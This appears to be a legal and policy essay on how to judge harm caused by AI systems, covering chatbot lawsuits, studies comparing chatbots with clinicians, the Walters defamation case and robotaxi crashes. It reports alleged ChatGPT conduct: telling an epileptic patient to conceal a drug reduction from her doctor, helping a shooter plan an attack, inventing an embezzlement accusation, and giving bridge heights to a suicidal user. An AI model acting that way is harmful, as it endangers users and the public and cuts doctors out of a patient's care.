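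She had a doctor's appointment on 29 January. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised her not to mention the reduction and afterwards praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per milliliter; the laboratory range was 3 to 14.

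The plan's speed may be less of a problem than its advice that the patient hide the change from her own doctor. The drug's American label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, generally by about half each week, so 25 days is longer than the minimum. But that schedule is for doctors who already have a reason to withdraw the drug, and the label warns that stopping abruptly may bring on more seizures. A neurologist might have tried a lower dose or another drug for a patient worried about her speech, but it is hard to imagine a competent one advising her to keep the change secret.

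Causation is less certain. Her parents have to show that she would probably have lived if ChatGPT had given competent advice, such as telling her to raise the problem at her appointment. The blood test supports their case to the extent that it shows little of the drug was left. OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped taking it anyway, or that sudden death also strikes people with epilepsy who take their medication. The chat logs may help with the first argument, because they should record whether she had already decided to stop when she asked for a plan. Assessing the second requires medical evidence about how much the reduction raised her risk.

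OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told reporters that she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. That matters for deciding what to change now, but not for judging whether the advice met a doctor's standard in January.

The parents also claim that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The New York case *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) shows the limits of that argument. A chiropractor with no medical license treated a woman who then became paralyzed. The state's highest court held that he had to show the skill of a qualified doctor if he did a doctor's work, but that the missing license did not prove he lacked that skill. A later New York statute made unlicensed practice evidence of negligence, but the patient must still show that the treatment caused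 the injury. The missing license matters mainly because it helps identify whom to compare ChatGPT with.

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, which closely resembles the case of the man with the clot. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

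#### No duty to warn

OpenAI has responded most directly to the comparison with clinicians in lawsuits about violence. A former ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a motion to dismiss, denied owing the "special duty to warn" that psychotherapists owe when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The unredacted motion became public on 7 December.

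The duty it refers to comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman. After the student killed her, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

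The claimants might therefore not succeed even on their preferred baseline. If the shooter never named a target, a therapist who had read the same messages might have had no duty to warn anyone under the rule that OpenAI describes. The case is difficult for OpenAI because of what its staff knew. They had flagged and banned the account in June 2025 after the user repeatedly described gun violence, and had discussed calling the police before deciding against it. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the motion, attributes these details to *The Wall Street Journal*. A court that accepted a duty here might well compare those employees with other people trained to assess threats, not with a therapist.

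OpenAI made a similar argument in September 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a Florida lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing, argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. State authorities say that it gave him information about when and where he would find the most people and about guns and ammunition, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

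That argument is a stronger answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody than to the claim that ChatGPT should not have given the gunman what he asked for. Anyone who helps a stranger plan an attack may be at fault, even without a therapist's duties, so a therapist is not the natural comparison for the second claim. What the person answering could reasonably have suspected still matters, and the two sides disagree about that.

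#### It would have happened anyway

The other main defense is that the chatbot made no difference. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In the Habib case, by contrast, the family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

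A person's history neither proves nor rules out that a chatbot caused harm. Raine's risk factors belong in the baseline, just as the clot does in the case of the man with the sore calf, so the comparison is with what would have happened to a boy with the same risk factors who received better replies. Good replies often matter most for people at high risk. The lack of another explanation for a death also does not show that the chatbot caused it.

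Counting good replies doesn't settle whether an AI caused harm either. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A nurse who had given sound advice 1,800 times could still be liable for one reply that hurt somebody. OpenAI also says that the shooter's ChatGPT activity fell by over 90% after she announced that she was moving to other AI tools. That claim is more relevant, because if she got similar material elsewhere, correcting ChatGPT's replies might have changed little.

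CyberScoop quotes the complaint in the Florida State case as calling ChatGPT's condition "a substantial factor in causing the harm". That sounds easier to prove than but-for causation. However, Florida's standard jury instruction generally requires that the loss would not have occurred but for the negligence, so Joshi will probably still have to say what would have happened without the negligence.

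#### What courts have decided

The most important ruling on duty came in May 2025, in a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. The company argued that she had not alleged any recognized legal duty, according to a summary by George Mason University (2026). Judge Anne Conway held that the mother had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm, and that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

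Conway's ruling let the case continue without finding that the company had breached a duty or that its app had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could decide either question. In a later case over a murder and suicide, a federal judge allowed claims against OpenAI to proceed alongside a similar state case, but Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that he decided only whether the two cases overlapped too much.

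Whether a chatbot must meet a clinician's standard therefore remains open. OpenAI argues in the San Francisco cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. That could make the professional baseline more important, because people who sue over bad services usually have to prove negligence. Legislators can also create duties. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, so a claimant can cite a missing procedure without proving what a therapist would have done.

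### Chatbots and clinicians on the same cases

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested the assumption behind the lawsuits. They used guidelines for therapists to define an appropriate response and wrote ten messages from imaginary users with suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms. In one, the user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges in New York. Sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. Commercial therapy chatbots did so less than 60% of the time, and some answered the bridge question by giving the heights of bridges. General models, including GPT-4o, did better than the therapy chatbots but worse than the therapists.

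The test was small, with ten messages and 16 therapists, and the therapists knew that researchers would read their replies. The 93% figure is still useful to a court because it shows that qualified people also give some poor answers to such messages. One poor answer therefore does not show that a chatbot is worse than a therapist.

Scholich and colleagues (2025) compared the replies of 17 therapists and several chatbots to two scripted scenarios. The therapists did more to get the user to elaborate, while the chatbots offered more reassurance and suggestions. The health assistant in the invented case also failed to get enough detail when it told the man what was probably wrong without asking about swelling or travel.

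Other comparisons favor AI. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch and colleagues had 830 people read replies by therapists and ChatGPT to 18 short descriptions of couples' problems. Participants could barely tell the two apart and rated ChatGPT's replies more highly. But they were judging how good a reply seemed, and a warm reply can seem excellent while missing a danger that a therapist would notice.

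In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult by text with either a Google system called AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. Both sides worked under the same conditions, but doctors rarely consult by text and would normally examine the patient. The study is therefore a fair test of whether a doctor limited to text would have done better, but it is weak evidence about whether the patient should have seen a doctor in person.

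In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (revised in 2025), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave an OpenAI model and two experienced doctors the written records of nearly 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department. From the information available at triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two thirds of cases, and the doctors did so in about half.

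An AI can perform well on average and still give dangerous advice in urgent cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 cases, each presented in 16 versions. Doctors had decided beforehand how urgently each patient needed care. The product recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but it understated the urgency of 52% of all emergencies. It advised some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

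Newer models outperform most of those in these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current chatbots. But the old models are the right ones to test for the lawsuits. GPT-4o is the model blamed in the Wan complaint, and a court has to judge what it wrote at the time.

A court can't tell from average performance whether a particular reply was careless. The doctors compared with AMIE could have outperformed it on the claimant's rare condition even if AMIE did better on average, and a chatbot that did worse than therapists overall may have answered this user well. An expert witness would do better to show suitable professionals the claimant's actual messages, without revealing the outcome, and ask how they would have replied and why.

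### When no professional was available

The main objection to this baseline is that many people who ask a chatbot for help could not have asked a professional. About half of American adults with a mental illness receive no treatment in a given year. The man with the clot sent his text at ten at night. Comparing the assistant with a nurse he couldn't reach seems to blame the assistant for the shortage of nurses. The comparison could also do harm if companies respond by telling everyone to see a doctor, because people with nobody else to ask would lose an adviser that was often right.

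The objection is correct about whether the product does good overall. Suppose that among 1,000 people in distress with nobody else to turn to, 40 would come to serious harm without a chatbot, 30 with it, and 15 if its replies were as good as a trained counselor's. The chatbot protects ten people from serious harm, so withdrawing it would be a mistake. But 15 of the 30 people who still come to harm would have been safe with better replies.

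Because of those 15, a shortage of professionals is a weak defense of the replies themselves. Counselors' time is scarce, but the company would not have to hire 1,000 counselors to meet the baseline, which only compares the chatbot's reply with what a competent counselor would have written with the same information. A model that can write a good reply can send it about as easily as a bad one. If no model at the time could have written a good reply, the shortage is a somewhat stronger defense, though the company still had to decide whether to let its product answer.

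Defenders of the professional baseline add that a product should meet the standard it leads people to expect. American law has a similar principle for human advisers. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, requires someone who provides professional services to have the normal skill of that profession, unless they have claimed to have more or less. That principle would require a company to provide expert answers if it advertised them, but not if it plainly offered a conversation partner.

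Much then depends on what counts as a representation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Such a disclaimer deserves some weight, but less if the product goes on to diagnose and treat. A user given a day-by-day dosing schedule has more reason to trust it than to remember the terms of service. California also forbids AI products from suggesting, through their wording or features, that a licensed health professional is providing the care.

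The most defensible rule is to choose the comparator according to what the product did in the conversation. If it listened sympathetically and encouraged somebody to call a friend, *Nally* is a reasonable guide and a clinician's standard would be too strict. If it diagnosed somebody or planned their medication, it took on part of a clinician's job, and its advice should be as safe as a clinician's. Under this rule, a chatbot could still tell some people to stay at home rather than go to hospital, as competent nurses often do, but it would first have to ask the questions a nurse would ask.

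A shortage of professionals is not a reason to reject this comparison when the user had access to one. Bowen Wan's parents say that she saw her doctor 13 days after the plan began, and that ChatGPT had advised her to keep the plan from the doctor, the person best placed to stop it.

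## Comparing with the best possible conduct

Once machines do a job better than professionals, holding them to a professional's standard is lenient. The ideal-agent baseline avoids this by comparing the AI with the best conduct achievable in the situation. But people mean different things by "best", so the same conduct can pass one version of this test and fail another.

### Three versions of the ideal

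In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system can either clear a patient or recommend a needle biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little lung tissue for testing. It clears a man with a tiny spot on one lung, which turns out to be cancer and kills him.

Among 10,000 patients with a spot like his, 10 have a cancer that will kill them without early treatment, which saves 9 of the 10. The biopsy kills 15 in every 10,000 patients. The hospital also had a scan of the man's lungs from the year before in its archive, but nobody had connected the archive to the AI. Software that compares old and new scans would have had a two-in-three chance of detecting that the spot had grown.

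| Version of the ideal | What it would have done | Chance that he would have lived | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Recommended a biopsy, knowing that he had cancer | 90% | The AI's answer probably cost him his life |
| Best action on the information available | Cleared him, because testing all 10,000 patients would save nine and kill 15 | 0% | The AI made the right decision |
| Best system that could feasibly have been built | Compared the scan with last year's | 60% (⅔ × 90%) | A better system would probably have saved him |

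Nobody can achieve perfect foresight, so it doesn't strictly belong in the ideal-agent baseline, but it is useful as an upper limit. Perfect foresight would save nine of the ten patients with cancer and the comparison software would save six, so detecting cancer better than the software does could save at most three more.

The difference between the best action and the best system depends on what the reviewer treats as fixed. If the AI could have opened the archive and didn't, opening it was part of the best action available, and clearing the man without looking was an error. A reviewer who uses this baseline should therefore list the information, tools and permissions the imagined agent has.

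### The case for a standard above the human one

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi write in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car's lidar reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system, and the operator in the driver's seat was watching a television show on her phone.

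Tempe police later concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. But if Marchant and Bazzi are right, a comparison with an unaided human driver would clear the car, even though it had detected the pedestrian in time to save her life. The best argument for a higher standard is that a machine can be far more capable than a person, and a human standard excuses any harm that the machine could have prevented but a person could not.

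Suppose nurses catch 70 of every 100 cases of a dangerous infection, and an AI monitor can catch 95. To save money, a hospital runs the monitor on a setting that catches 80. The monitor still outperforms the nurses, so it meets the human standard, but the hospital misses 15 of every 100 cases that it could have caught.

The argument is especially strong when a review is meant to prevent a recurrence, because the review's recommendations don't have to punish anyone. If the reviewer of the lung case asked only whether a radiologist would have cleared the man on the same single scan, the answer might well be yes. The hospital would then leave its archive unconnected, and six more of the next 10,000 patients with such spots would die.

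### Reasonable alternative design

American product law has a practical version of the best-feasible-system test. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative must have been practicable when the company sold the product, and it doesn't count if it would have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Many states require claimants to show such an alternative, though some also let them rely on how safe ordinary consumers expect a product to be.

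Courts weigh the safety gain against the cost and any loss of usefulness. In the lung case, suppose comparing the scans costs $10 a patient and leads to extra biopsies for about 20 of the 10,000 patients. The hospital would pay $100,000 to save six lives, or about $17,000 per life, and the extra biopsies would almost never kill anyone. Comparing the scans would then be a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative.

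With AI products, the alternative can be a rival's model. A claimant can give that model the same input and see whether it does better, but the model must have been available at the time and have done a comparable job. A chatbot that refused every medical question would not have told the man with the clot to wait a week, but it would not have done a comparable job either, because it would have been useless to everyone who needed medical advice.

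An earlier version of the same product can be a more persuasive baseline, because the developer had already built it. Suppose the health assistant used to ask about recent travel, but stopped after an update that made its answers shorter. The developer might reply that the new version makes fewer mistakes overall. The claimant could accept that and still argue that the developer should have kept the question.

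The alternative can also be a safeguard added to the existing model. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Eugene Volokh observes that if an AI program can spot errors in its own output when a user asks for more detail, it could perhaps recheck its work automatically whenever a statement seems to accuse someone of misconduct. He adds that some claims over a missing safeguard may fail because the safeguard is technically infeasible or undermines useful features.

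The car in the Tempe crash already had an emergency braking system. Uber said it had disabled the system to reduce erratic driving, which is a legitimate concern. A court would therefore need to know how often the system braked unnecessarily, and whether Uber could have reduced the danger another way, such as by alerting the operator.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

These comparisons judge a machine by what a better machine would have done. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes starting with the human standard and eventually applying the machine standard to people as well.

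American courts usually judge people by negligence, but they can hold the supplier of a defective product strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Abbott argues that this difference discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. He proposes that once a supplier has shown that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did. The supplier would still be liable if the machine's conduct fell below that standard.

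Koopman and Widen's reasonable driver standard makes the same comparison, but they want to spare victims the expense of proving that software was defective, while Abbott wants to reduce suppliers' liability. Abbott accepts that injured people would find it harder to recover damages, but thinks most consumers would rather avoid an injury than be compensated for it. He probably overstates how strict the present law is, because a claimant who has to show a reasonable alternative design must already prove much of what a negligence claim requires.

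Abbott makes a more radical proposal: once machines are safer than people and practical to use, courts should judge people by what a machine would have done. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 mph. An automated car of the same model would stop in about 100 feet. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 88 feet before braking and then needs roughly 75 more, so even an attentive driver would hit the child. That driver might not be liable today but would be under Abbott's rule.

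Courts already hold people to standards they can't meet, harsh as that sounds. In *Nettleship*, the court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. Abbott argues that good drivers will become below-average ones when most cars drive themselves, and that their victims will be injured just as badly. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for the accidents that a machine would have avoided.

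Abbott would not apply the rule where no suitable machine existed, where the defendant couldn't get one, or where it cost too much. For example, nobody would have to buy a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million. Abbott would also make an exception where another consideration, such as a regulation requiring a human operator, outweighed the case for using the machine.

Abbott's rule looks at how the machine would have handled the particular event, not at its average record. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is generally ten times safer than a person but only half as safe on ice. A human driver skids on black ice and crashes. If courts asked whether a reasonable person would have let the car drive, she might lose, because the car is generally safer. Under Abbott's rule she would probably win, because the machine would probably have crashed too.

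Eventually courts would judge machines against each other, perhaps comparing a self-driving Audi's stopping time with those of self-driving Volvos. Abbott leaves open whether the standard should be the customary, the average or the safest technology, and the choice could decide a case. Suppose five makers' cars stop in 90, 100, 100, 105 and 115 feet, and the one that needs 105 feet hits a child who ran out 95 feet ahead. Only the safest car would have stopped in time, so the maker of the car that hit the child is at fault only if the safest technology sets the standard. Abbott's *Reasonable Robots* (2020) extends the argument to AI in general.

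### When every crash looks avoidable

Marchant and Bazzi worry about a standard that rises as the technology improves. Automated vehicles can see and react so much better than people that, after almost any crash, a lawyer can argue that the vehicle should have detected and avoided the danger. Manufacturers could therefore face more liability even as the number of crashes falls, which might deter them from selling cars that would save lives.

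Invented figures show how this could happen. Human drivers have 100 crashes, of which carmakers pay for two, and drivers and their insurers pay for the rest. Automated cars make the roads much safer, with only 40 crashes over the same distance, but their makers pay for 30 of them, 15 times as many as before.

Whether that would keep the cars off the market depends partly on their price. Owners would no longer have to insure themselves against most crashes, so they could pay more for the car, and crashes would cost less in total. Makers would be more deterred if they couldn't raise their prices enough, or if juries added large punitive damages. Marchant and Bazzi expect punitive damages to be larger and more frequent than in past vehicle cases, partly because jurors may distrust an exotic technology that injures people despite its makers' promises of safety.

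Marchant and Bazzi also describe a 2017 collision in San Francisco between a motorcyclist and a self-driving General Motors car that had begun to change lanes and then moved back. The police blamed only the motorcyclist in their report, but he sued and General Motors settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving. One settlement is weak evidence of a trend, since companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid publicity.

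Their warning applies most strongly to a baseline of perfect foresight, which would prevent nearly every crash. A design that the maker could have chosen beforehand, at a sensible price and without causing other crashes, would have prevented far fewer. The requirement to name a reasonable alternative therefore gives manufacturers some protection. The protection is weaker for software, because after any accident an expert can describe a few lines of code that would have prevented it. Courts can deal with this by asking how the proposed code would have performed on thousands of other trips.

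### Telling designers in advance

Designers have a related complaint, that they can't build a car to meet a standard defined only after the crash. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article, examines this complaint through a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school during morning drop-off, and a Waymo robotaxi braked but hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that a human driver would have hit the child harder. Koopman answers such arguments by saying that a careful driver would already have slowed down.

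The article discusses the complaint as an objection to holding robotaxis to a professional driver's standard, but the complaint applies even more strongly to an ideal driver's standard. Two good bus drivers may pass the same row of parked cars at different speeds, and nobody thinks either is wrong until a child runs out. Engineers have to choose a speed before they know what will happen. If every crash is then treated as proof that the car should have gone slower, no automated car can ever be in the right.

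The author finds this unconvincing for Santa Monica, where a crossing guard, double-parked cars and visible children gave plenty of warning. Pilots and doctors also use discretion, yet their professions have developed workable standards for judging them. The author is more concerned that companies' explanations after each incident will become unwritten rules, and that companies will be liable for breaking them. At the extreme, robotaxis would avoid busy streets altogether. The author doesn't expect that, but would rather not move in that direction at all.

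The article proposes firm rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as construction sites and school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would promise beforehand not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. This division is sensible because an engineer can program a maximum speed past a school at drop-off, and a reviewer can check it. For less predictable situations, a company could record before release how it expects the car to behave and why, so a reviewer can judge that reasoning without relying on the outcome.

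### Walters v. OpenAI

Language models raise the same problem, because every developer knows that its model will sometimes invent facts. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. He then started a new conversation and gave it a link to the complaint instead. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but when he persisted, it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

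Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on 19 May 2025 (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

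Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's reasoning on negligence in Walters's suit against OpenAI. Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had failed to use them. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would invent facts. The judge replied that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise any developer that operated a language model would be liable for the model's errors, however careful the developer was, and that would be strict liability.

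This is narrower than a rule that a developer can't be negligent unless someone shows a better-performing system. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) comes closest to arguing for such a rule. It cites an expert's testimony that all such models can make this kind of mistake and that no company has fully eliminated it. The ABA Journal reports that the judge relied on the same expert's opinion that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. But the claim failed because Walters had no evidence of what reasonable care required, and a better model is only one kind of such evidence.

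The mistake in Riehl's conversation may have been preventable even though every model makes mistakes. If one chatbot invents accusations in 30 of 100 conversations like Riehl's and another does so in two, the second is a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative, even though it still makes the mistake. Riehl's own conversation suggested another possible alternative. ChatGPT had already said, correctly, that it couldn't open the link, so Walters could have asked an expert whether OpenAI had a practical way to make it keep to that answer.

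Walters made little use of such arguments. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although a section of OpenAI's brief did deny it. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a claimant with test results from a rival model would fare.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the decision because it rewards companies that warn users and work to reduce errors. Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but he sees a problem with relying on industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets them and will probably always meet them. *The T.J. Hooper* offers an answer, because the tugboat owners lost even though few competitors supplied radios. Being ahead of the industry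 is good evidence of care, but a court can still ask whether the whole industry has neglected a cheap precaution.

The warnings may also protect developers less in future. Tedone (2026) argues in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that as people come to rely on AI in everyday and professional decisions, it will be harder to claim that a reasonable user would not take its statements as fact.

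### Redesign and blame

The best feasible system is a good basis for redesign even when nobody did anything wrong. A reviewer can recommend connecting the hospital's archive as soon as the expected benefit outweighs the expense and the harm from any new errors. This holds even if no other hospital has done it, or the software didn't exist when the man had his scan.

Blame requires more, because the law expects reasonable conduct, not the best imaginable. The alternative must have existed or been feasible before the harm, and the developer or operator must have had good reason to adopt it. The hospital would bear little blame if the comparison software went on sale a month after the scan, but much more if it had owned the software for a year and ignored a radiologist's request to switch it on. The Tempe crash is closer to the second case, since Uber chose to disable a safeguard it already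 had and left braking to an operator whose attention could wander.

American evidence law helps keep redesign separate from blame. If the hospital connects its archive a month after the man's death, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents his family from using that change to prove that the hospital was negligent or the system defective, so the hospital need not fear that fixing the problem will be treated as an admission of fault. But if the hospital tells the court that connecting the archive was never feasible, the family can use the change as evidence that it was.

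## Reconstructing a single event

After choosing a comparator, a reviewer still has to work out when it takes over in the event under review and what it would have done. The moment it takes over is the branch point, where the imagined alternative departs from what happened. In the dispute over the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026, moving the branch point back by a few seconds can reverse the finding.

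### The collision on 24th Street

The basic facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and hurried into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

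In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo says its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says its "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, the collision with the human driver would have had more than five times the energy of the actual one.

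Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that avoiding crashes takes more than quick reactions. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time expects a child to appear from between the cars, and slows down before one does. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he adds that such a driver might have taken a different route, and points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

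Waymo and Koopman could both be right, because they start the comparison at different moments. Waymo imagines a human driver taking over as the girl emerges, when the car is already doing 17 mph, while Koopman imagines one taking over early enough to choose the speed or even the street.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating the question Koopman raises. NHTSA opened the case with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings and whether it kept to the posted speed limits.

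According to the NTSB, the car hit the girl in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 meters) after the end of a 15 mph zone, so it was well below the limit at the time. Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that it had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the distances don't show it. If the girl appeared when the car was 5 meters away, the car had already traveled 7 meters beyond the slower zone, which is enough to go from 15 to 17 mph with gentle acceleration. The car's speed log would settle whether it exceeded 15 mph in the slower zone.

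Newton also writes that the NTSB concluded the car was not reckless, but the preliminary report contains no such conclusion. The NTSB had still not published a probable cause in September 2026. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reported no outcome.

### The stopping distances

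A simple calculation shows how much depends on the branch point. It assumes the girl came into view 5.1 meters ahead of the car, both drivers brake at 7 meters per second squared, and the machine takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and the human 0.5 seconds. Nobody has published these figures for the collision, so these are illustrative values that roughly reproduce the two speeds Waymo gave.

During the reaction time, the car continues at its original speed. It then brakes over whatever distance is left:

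(impact speed)² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

Here v is the approach speed, a the braking rate, d the warning distance and t the reaction time. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. If vt is greater than d, the car reaches the girl before the brakes come on.

At 17 mph (7.6 meters per second), the machine travels 1.5 meters before braking and has 3.6 meters left, so it hits her at about 6 mph. The human travels 3.8 meters before braking and has only 1.3 meters left, so the human hits her at about 14 mph. The table gives the results for other approach speeds.

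| Approach speed | Machine (reacts in 0.2 s) | Human (reacts in 0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops after 2.3 m | Stops after 3.7 m |
| 15 mph | Stops after 4.6 m | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 13 mph | Hits her at 19 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |

Waymo compares the machine with a human driver when both are traveling at 17 mph, and the machine does better. If Koopman's careful driver approaches at 10 mph, they stop 1.4 meters short of the girl despite reacting more slowly than the machine. Under these assumptions, a human would have avoided her at any speed below about 12.6 mph. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a careful driver would have been going slower than that.

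The robotaxi itself would have stopped in time from 16 mph. That margin is too small to support a finding, but it does suggest that driving slightly slower would have made a big difference for a car that reacts so quickly.

The assumed reaction times are short, and other values fit just as well. The impact speeds would be the same if the machine took 0.7 seconds to react, the human took 1 second, and the girl appeared 8.9 meters ahead. Waymo's two figures determine only the gap between the reaction times, about 0.3 seconds at this rate of braking. With the longer times, the answer to Koopman's question hardly changes: a human would have avoided the girl at any speed below about 14 mph.

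### Waymo's attentive driver

The human in Waymo's comparison was a reference driver, a computer model of how a person would drive. Engineers put it into a simulation of the event in place of the real driver. Waymo's announcement doesn't name the model, but Koopman thinks it is similar to NIEON, which models a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses NIEON. Engineers recreate a conflict that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. They use the model, which is based on data from human drivers, to determine when an attentive person would respond and how that person would brake or swerve. They simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever has the best outcome.

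This treats the human generously, since a real driver has to pick one maneuver without knowing how it will end. Real drivers also sometimes look away from the road, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) state in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that nobody is always as attentive as NIEON. They simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%.

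NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for reactions, and if anything Waymo understated how well its car reacted compared with ordinary people. But the simulations start only once a conflict exists. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision after entering one, and they tested only the second. A model used this way can't show whether a driver should have been going more slowly beforehand.

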